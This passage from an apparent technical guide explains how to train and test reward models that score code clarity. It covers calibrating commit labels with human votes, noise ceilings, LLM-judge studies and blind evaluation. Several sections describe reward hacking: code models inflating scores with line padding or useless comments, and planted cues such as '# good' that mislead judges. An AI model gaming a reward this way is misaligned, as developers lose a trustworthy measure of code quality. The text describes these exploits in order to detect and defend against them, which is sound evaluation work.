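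*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 agent-written pull requests and concludes that merge outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent's work. Some requests were rejected because of a project's workflow rather than a fault in the code, and 15.4% of the merged requests needed explicit involvement from a reviewer.

Those reviewer interventions may be more useful than the merges. If a reviewer writes "please flatten this nesting" and the author does so, the versions before and after the comment form a pair, and the comment shows whether the objection was about clarity. The reviewer has compared the code with a better alternative, at least mentally. Such pairs are rarer than commits. Authors may also comply badly, or only to get the change accepted, so annotators should check a sample without knowing which version came first.

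### A mixed plan

Someone building a reward model can use cheap labels for most of the data and a small set of human votes to check how reliable those labels are. Suppose the cheap labels cover 100,000 commit pairs, divided into changes to names, structure, comments and layout. Three human votes on every pair would cost $900,000 at $3 per judgment.

Instead, the builder draws 250 pairs at random from each of the four groups and asks one programmer to vote on each pair. The two versions are shown in random order, without indicating which is newer. This costs $3,000. One vote per pair is enough because the builder only needs an average for each group. If programmers prefer the newer version in 80% of the sampled name changes, the true share for that group is probably between 75% and 85%.

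The builder can then give every commit in that group a soft label of 0.8 instead of 1, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 points. If the share for comments is only 52%, those commits provide almost no evidence of what programmers prefer, and the builder should leave them out. An average can combine opposite cases, such as comments that explain a decision and comments that repeat the code, so it may be worth splitting such a group and sampling again.

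The calibrated commits are good data for a first stage of training, which a second stage can follow with human labels on the target model's own code. Paul and colleagues trained in a similar order, with general preferences before code preferences. In one comparison without their additional training losses, the general stage raised accuracy on readability and maintainability from 80.6% to 82.6%. For the second stage, 3,000 single votes on informative pairs would cost $9,000. Another $2,500 would pay for 200 judgments from programmers who first make a small edit to the code, to look for kinds of code that quick reading undervalues. This brings the human part of the plan to $14,500.

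The calibration holds only for commits like those in the sample. Coding agents now write many of the commits a builder could mine, and programmers may judge those differently. If the builder adds commits by agents or uses a different model as the filter, programmers need to judge a new random sample before the builder trains on those labels.

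## Testing the reward model against programmers

A reward model can fit its training labels well and still misjudge new code. Developers usually test it by preference accuracy, the share of pairs on which it gives the higher score to the version programmers preferred. To interpret this number, they need test pairs that are truly new to the model and need to know the highest accuracy possible.

### Holding out tasks, repositories and annotators

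Suppose annotators compared all six pairs of four versions of `overdue_total`, and the developers set aside a random tenth of all their pairs for testing. Each version in a test pair also belongs to two other pairs, so there is a 98% chance that both versions appear in the training data. If annotators preferred the early-skip version to the nested one in the training pairs, and the nested one to the version with single-letter names, the model can predict that the early-skip version beats the one with single-letter names without being able to judge any other function.

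Related pairs cause problems during training too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that comparisons from the same labeling task were highly correlated, and that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that people had ranked four to nine answers per prompt, giving up to 36 pairs, and that the developers addressed the overfitting by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch. Developers should likewise keep all the pairs from one task together when they divide data into training and test sets.

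Functions from one repository share names, helper functions and coding habits. A model could do well on new functions from a billing project because it has learned that the project's code uses the word "invoice" and returns early. Each repository, along with any copies of it, should therefore go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Paul and colleagues split their commits this way and also left about three months between the training and test periods.

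Some of the test annotators should be new as well. Suppose 73% of the training annotators prefer comprehensions to loops, but only 40% of the code's future readers do. On new pairs that compare a comprehension with a loop, a model that always favors the comprehension would agree with 73% of the training annotators' labels but only 40% of the future readers' labels.

Holding out both tasks and annotators wastes votes unless the developers plan for it. If they randomly hold out 20% of each after collecting the data, 64% of the votes remain for training, and only 4% come from new annotators on new tasks. The other 32% involve either a new annotator or a new task but not both, so they belong in neither set. Assigning the test annotators only to test tasks from the start avoids most of this loss. Developers can use a few votes by training annotators on the test tasks to tell whether a drop in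 accuracy comes from the new code or the new people.

### The noise ceiling

If a developer agrees with the majority of programmers on 70% of pairs, a model that predicts the majority perfectly scores 70% on that developer's labels. This limit is called the noise ceiling. It is the highest accuracy any model can reach on labels that people disagree about, unless the model also has information about who is judging.

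Majority labels raise this ceiling by an amount that depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

| Votes per test label | Every pair splits 70–30 | Half the pairs split 90–10, half 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |

How good an accuracy of 66% is therefore depends on the test set. It is 16 of the 20 points a model could gain over guessing when the test set uses single votes, but 16 of 34 when it uses five votes on pairs that all split 70–30.

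A model can also come close to the accuracy ceiling while missing most of the code that developers find unreadable. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, the model trained only on other people's ratings matched individual developers' labels 58% of the time on Scalabrino and colleagues' data, close to the ceiling of 64%. But on average it found only 17% of the snippets that a developer had called unreadable, while an ideal predictor of the majority would have found 42%. The model did well overall mainly because it called most snippets readable, which was also the most common label.

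Developers have to estimate the ceiling on accuracy from a few votes per pair, and they can easily set it too high. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphics. The designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36% and split 3–2 on 47%. Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling at 74.1%, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four.

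However, their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it counts each designer's own vote toward the majority. Five people flipping coins would have a ceiling of 69% by this formula. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting ties as half right, gives about 60% for the designers' votes.

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) shows a similar gap for synthetic speech. On recordings from commercial systems, individual listeners agreed with the majority 76% of the time, counting only pairs with a clear majority. But when the researchers randomly split the 15 listeners for each pair into halves, the halves' majorities matched only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

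Using separate votes to estimate the ceiling and test the model avoids this problem. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one and scores the model on the other. If a model scores above the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats this as a warning that the ceiling is too low, test labels have leaked or the two procedures don't match, rather than as superhuman performance.

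When each pair has only three votes, developers can withhold each annotator's vote in turn. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this with HelpSteer3, but keeps a pair only if all the remaining annotators favor the same answer. A clarity test should also include pairs on which those annotators disagree, since dropping them inflates agreement.

### TRACE: 13 automated judges and developers' real choices

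Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested how well automated judges predict the choices that developers make while working. Their method, TRACE, also looks for the reasons when judges and developers disagree. They used about 500 choices from each of three kinds of coding work:

- completions, where a developer picks one of two suggestions for continuing a file
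- edits, where a developer highlights some code, describes a change and picks one of two results
- chat, where a developer asks a coding question and picks one of two answers

The completions come from Copilot Arena, where most users accept the upper suggestion. Mittal and colleagues kept only the cases where the user chose the lower one, because people may accept the upper one without comparing the two.

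The 13 judges were seven general-purpose language models, four trained specifically to judge, and two reward models, PairRM and GRM-Gemma-2B. Mittal and colleagues also compared the developers' choices with the majority choice of other programmers on 30 examples per setting. The last column adds a 95% confidence interval calculated from those 30 examples.

| Setting | Best judge | PairRM | GRM-Gemma-2B | Other programmers' majority |
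|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68.1% | 50.6% | 60.8% | 83.3% (66–93%) |
| Edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 45.8% | 66.7% (49–81%) |
| Chat | 67.4% | 51.8% | 53.4% | 70.0% (52–83%) |

The best judges scored 6 to 18 percentage points above chance. These figures overstate the judges' accuracy because they leave out every pair on which the judge changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. Atla Selene 1, the best judge in chat, got only 24.4% of all pairs right, which implies that it chose consistently on little more than a third of them.

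On 500 examples, random guessing will usually score between about 45.6% and 54.4%, and five of the six results for the reward models are in that range. Both models are small, with 0.4 and 2 billion parameters, and could process only limited text, so Mittal and colleagues had to cut off some of the longer examples. But PairRM reached only 50% to 54% even on examples that fit in full. These results are a reason to test an off-the-shelf reward model on the intended kind of work before using it, but they don't show that a larger model trained on code preferences would fail.

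The comparison with other programmers is too small to show how much room for improvement remains. Their majority choice matched the developer's in 20 of 30 edits, so the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 81%. A judge that matches the developer 56% of the time is already doing as well as other people can if the true rate is near the bottom of that range, but much worse if it is near the top. With 300 examples and the same two-thirds agreement, the interval would narrow to about 61% to 72%.

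To find out what the judges were getting wrong, Mittal and colleagues used a language model to list ways the paired answers differed. They combined this list with criteria from engineers who had explained their own choices. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair did better on each criterion, and they used a regression to estimate how strongly each criterion predicted the choices of the developers and of each judge.

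The judges and developers differed significantly on eight criteria. In both completions and edits, the judges gave less weight to explicitness and clarity than the developers did. In one completion task, the developer chose a version that wrote out the starting case, but of the eight judges that chose consistently, five preferred a version that left it implicit. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while the developers preferred shorter ones.

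If some developers chose carelessly, their choices would be less strongly linked to every criterion. That could make a judge appear to overvalue a quality, but it can't explain why clarity influenced the developers' choices more than the judges'. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.1 decided which answer was clearer, so the result concerns clarity as labeled by that model. The judges also predate the current generation of models. Still, anyone who uses a language model to label clarity pairs should check for this bias, because a reward model trained on labels with this bias would undervalue explicit code.

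### Does the score move when the code changes?

A reward model can predict programmers' preferences without measuring clarity. If clearer programs in the test set also tend to have more comments, a model that counts comments will predict well. To detect this, developers can change one property of a program at a time and check how the model's score changes. The table shows some changes to `overdue_total` and how each should affect a good clarity score.

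| Change | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Remove "An invoice due today is not late yet" | Lower |
| Remove "add the amount to the total" | The same or higher |
| Copy the result into a second variable before returning it | Lower |
| Shorten `invoice` and `total` to `x` and `t` | Lower |
| Rename `total` to the misleading `paid_total` | Lower |
| Add the comment "clean, readable code" | No higher |

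*Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr's October 2026 paper, combines such a test with human ratings. The ratings cover 1,100 programs in six datasets, including the four already described. The damage test counts how often each model gave a program a lower score after one of the 13 edits described earlier. Wang and Barr also built their own model, a linear formula that uses 11 measurements, such as the number of operators per line and how poorly a small language model predicts the names in the code.

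| Model | Correlation with Buse and Weimer's ratings | Average correlation, six datasets | Damaged Java code scored lower | Java code with garbled names scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posnett and colleagues' formula | 0.75 | 0.53 | 33.5% | 18.4% |
| Scalabrino and colleagues' model | 0.69 | 0.49 | 61.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.54 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Wang and Barr's model | 0.67 | 0.64 | 93.8% | 86.7% |

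The two tests give nearly opposite rankings. The formula that agrees best with Buse and Weimer's ratings misses two-thirds of the damage, while GPT-6.1 Sol catches more of it but agrees less with the ratings. Posnett and colleagues developed the formula on Buse and Weimer's dataset, which gave it an advantage there. On the other five datasets, its correlation ranges from 0.32 to 0.61.

Wang and Barr tested their own model more strictly, by fitting it to five datasets and testing it on the sixth. But, as they acknowledge, they had used all six to choose the 11 measurements, so no dataset was completely new to the model. The damaged programs provide a separate check because Wang and Barr used them neither to choose the measurements nor to fit the model.

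Posnett and colleagues' formula also shows why developers should test padding. It calculates the log-odds that code is readable as

$$z = 8.87 - 0.033V + 0.40L - 1.5H$$

where $V$ depends on the number and variety of symbols, $L$ is the number of lines and $H$ measures how irregular the text is. Breaking the same statements over ten more lines adds 4 points and barely changes the other terms. Code with a 10% chance of being readable would then have a chance of about 86%. A code model trained on this score could earn a high reward just by pressing Enter.

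A reward model can respond correctly to a change in the code for the wrong reason. Wang and Barr's model gave 94% of the Java classes a lower score when their comments were removed, although none of its 11 measurements is about comments. Deleting comment lines raises the number of operators per line, which lowers the score. Adding useless comment lines would raise the score, so this model could reward them. The test wouldn't reveal this, because it only removes comments.

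An overall rate can also hide poor results on particular kinds of edit. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a lower score to only 42% of the Java classes in which decimal numbers had been rewritten in hexadecimal, such as `0x1e` for 30. Developers should therefore report the rate for each kind of edit separately.

Wang and Barr count any drop in score as a success and assume that every edit makes code less readable. Some of their edits are debatable, such as removing a variable that the code uses only once. Programmers should vote on a sample of the pairs of original and edited code to check this assumption, and their votes also show how far the score should move. If 80% prefer the original names, the gap in score should be about 1.39 points. A model with a gap of 0.05 still scores the original higher, but it would hardly discourage bad names during training.

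Some tests should include cues meant to mislead the model. *reWordBench* (2025) includes one that adds "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested language-model judges with six kinds of misleading cue, such as a statement in the code that it is correct. All the judges were highly susceptible, and larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Scalar reward models also have trouble with such attacks. On pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to fool a judge, Paul and colleagues' largest model was right 81% to 83% of the time and their smallest only 50% to 53%, about the same as guessing.

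### New developers compare the results blind

The final test is whether programmers prefer the code that the reward model helps produce. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a trained model with the same people who labeled its training data. Their approval shows that the model has learned to satisfy them, perhaps by exploiting quirks of the labeling process. Developers who labeled none of the training data should therefore judge the results, using new tasks.

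The first test uses the reward model to select code, which takes less compute than training on its scores. The code model writes 16 programs for each task that pass the tests, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A new group of developers then compares that program with one drawn at random from the same 16, without knowing which is which, and says which is clearer.

Selecting the highest-scoring programs already shows how strongly a bias in the reward model will affect the results. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with clarity as programmers judge it, and 0.5 with length. The selected programs are then about 0.5 standard deviations clearer than average, but 0.9 standard deviations longer, which is about 5 extra lines per program if the standard deviation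 of length is 6 lines.

If selection works, the next step is to train the code model with the reward model. The fairest baseline is a copy of the code model trained the same way but rewarded only for passing tests, so that any difference comes from the clarity score. With one vote per task, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true 60% preference for the new code. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 800. Both estimates apply when the votes are also spread over many developers.

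If the new programs are longer or have more comments than the baseline's, a separate group can compare the baseline with copies of the new programs that have had padding and redundant comments removed. Suppose programmers prefer the new code to the baseline 62% of the time, but the trimmed code only 51% of the time. The Bradley-Terry lead falls from 0.49 points to 0.04, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the padding and redundant comments. If programmers prefer the trimmed code at least 62% of the time, the structure and names have improved, and the extra material was unnecessary.

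Developers should run the blind comparison at several stages of training, because the reward can keep rising after programmers have stopped liking the results. If the new code wins 57% of comparisons at an early stage, 63% later and 54% at the end, they should keep the middle version and confirm its lead with another group of programmers. They can then use some of the same programs in a modification experiment like the one proposed earlier, to test whether the winning code is also easier to change.
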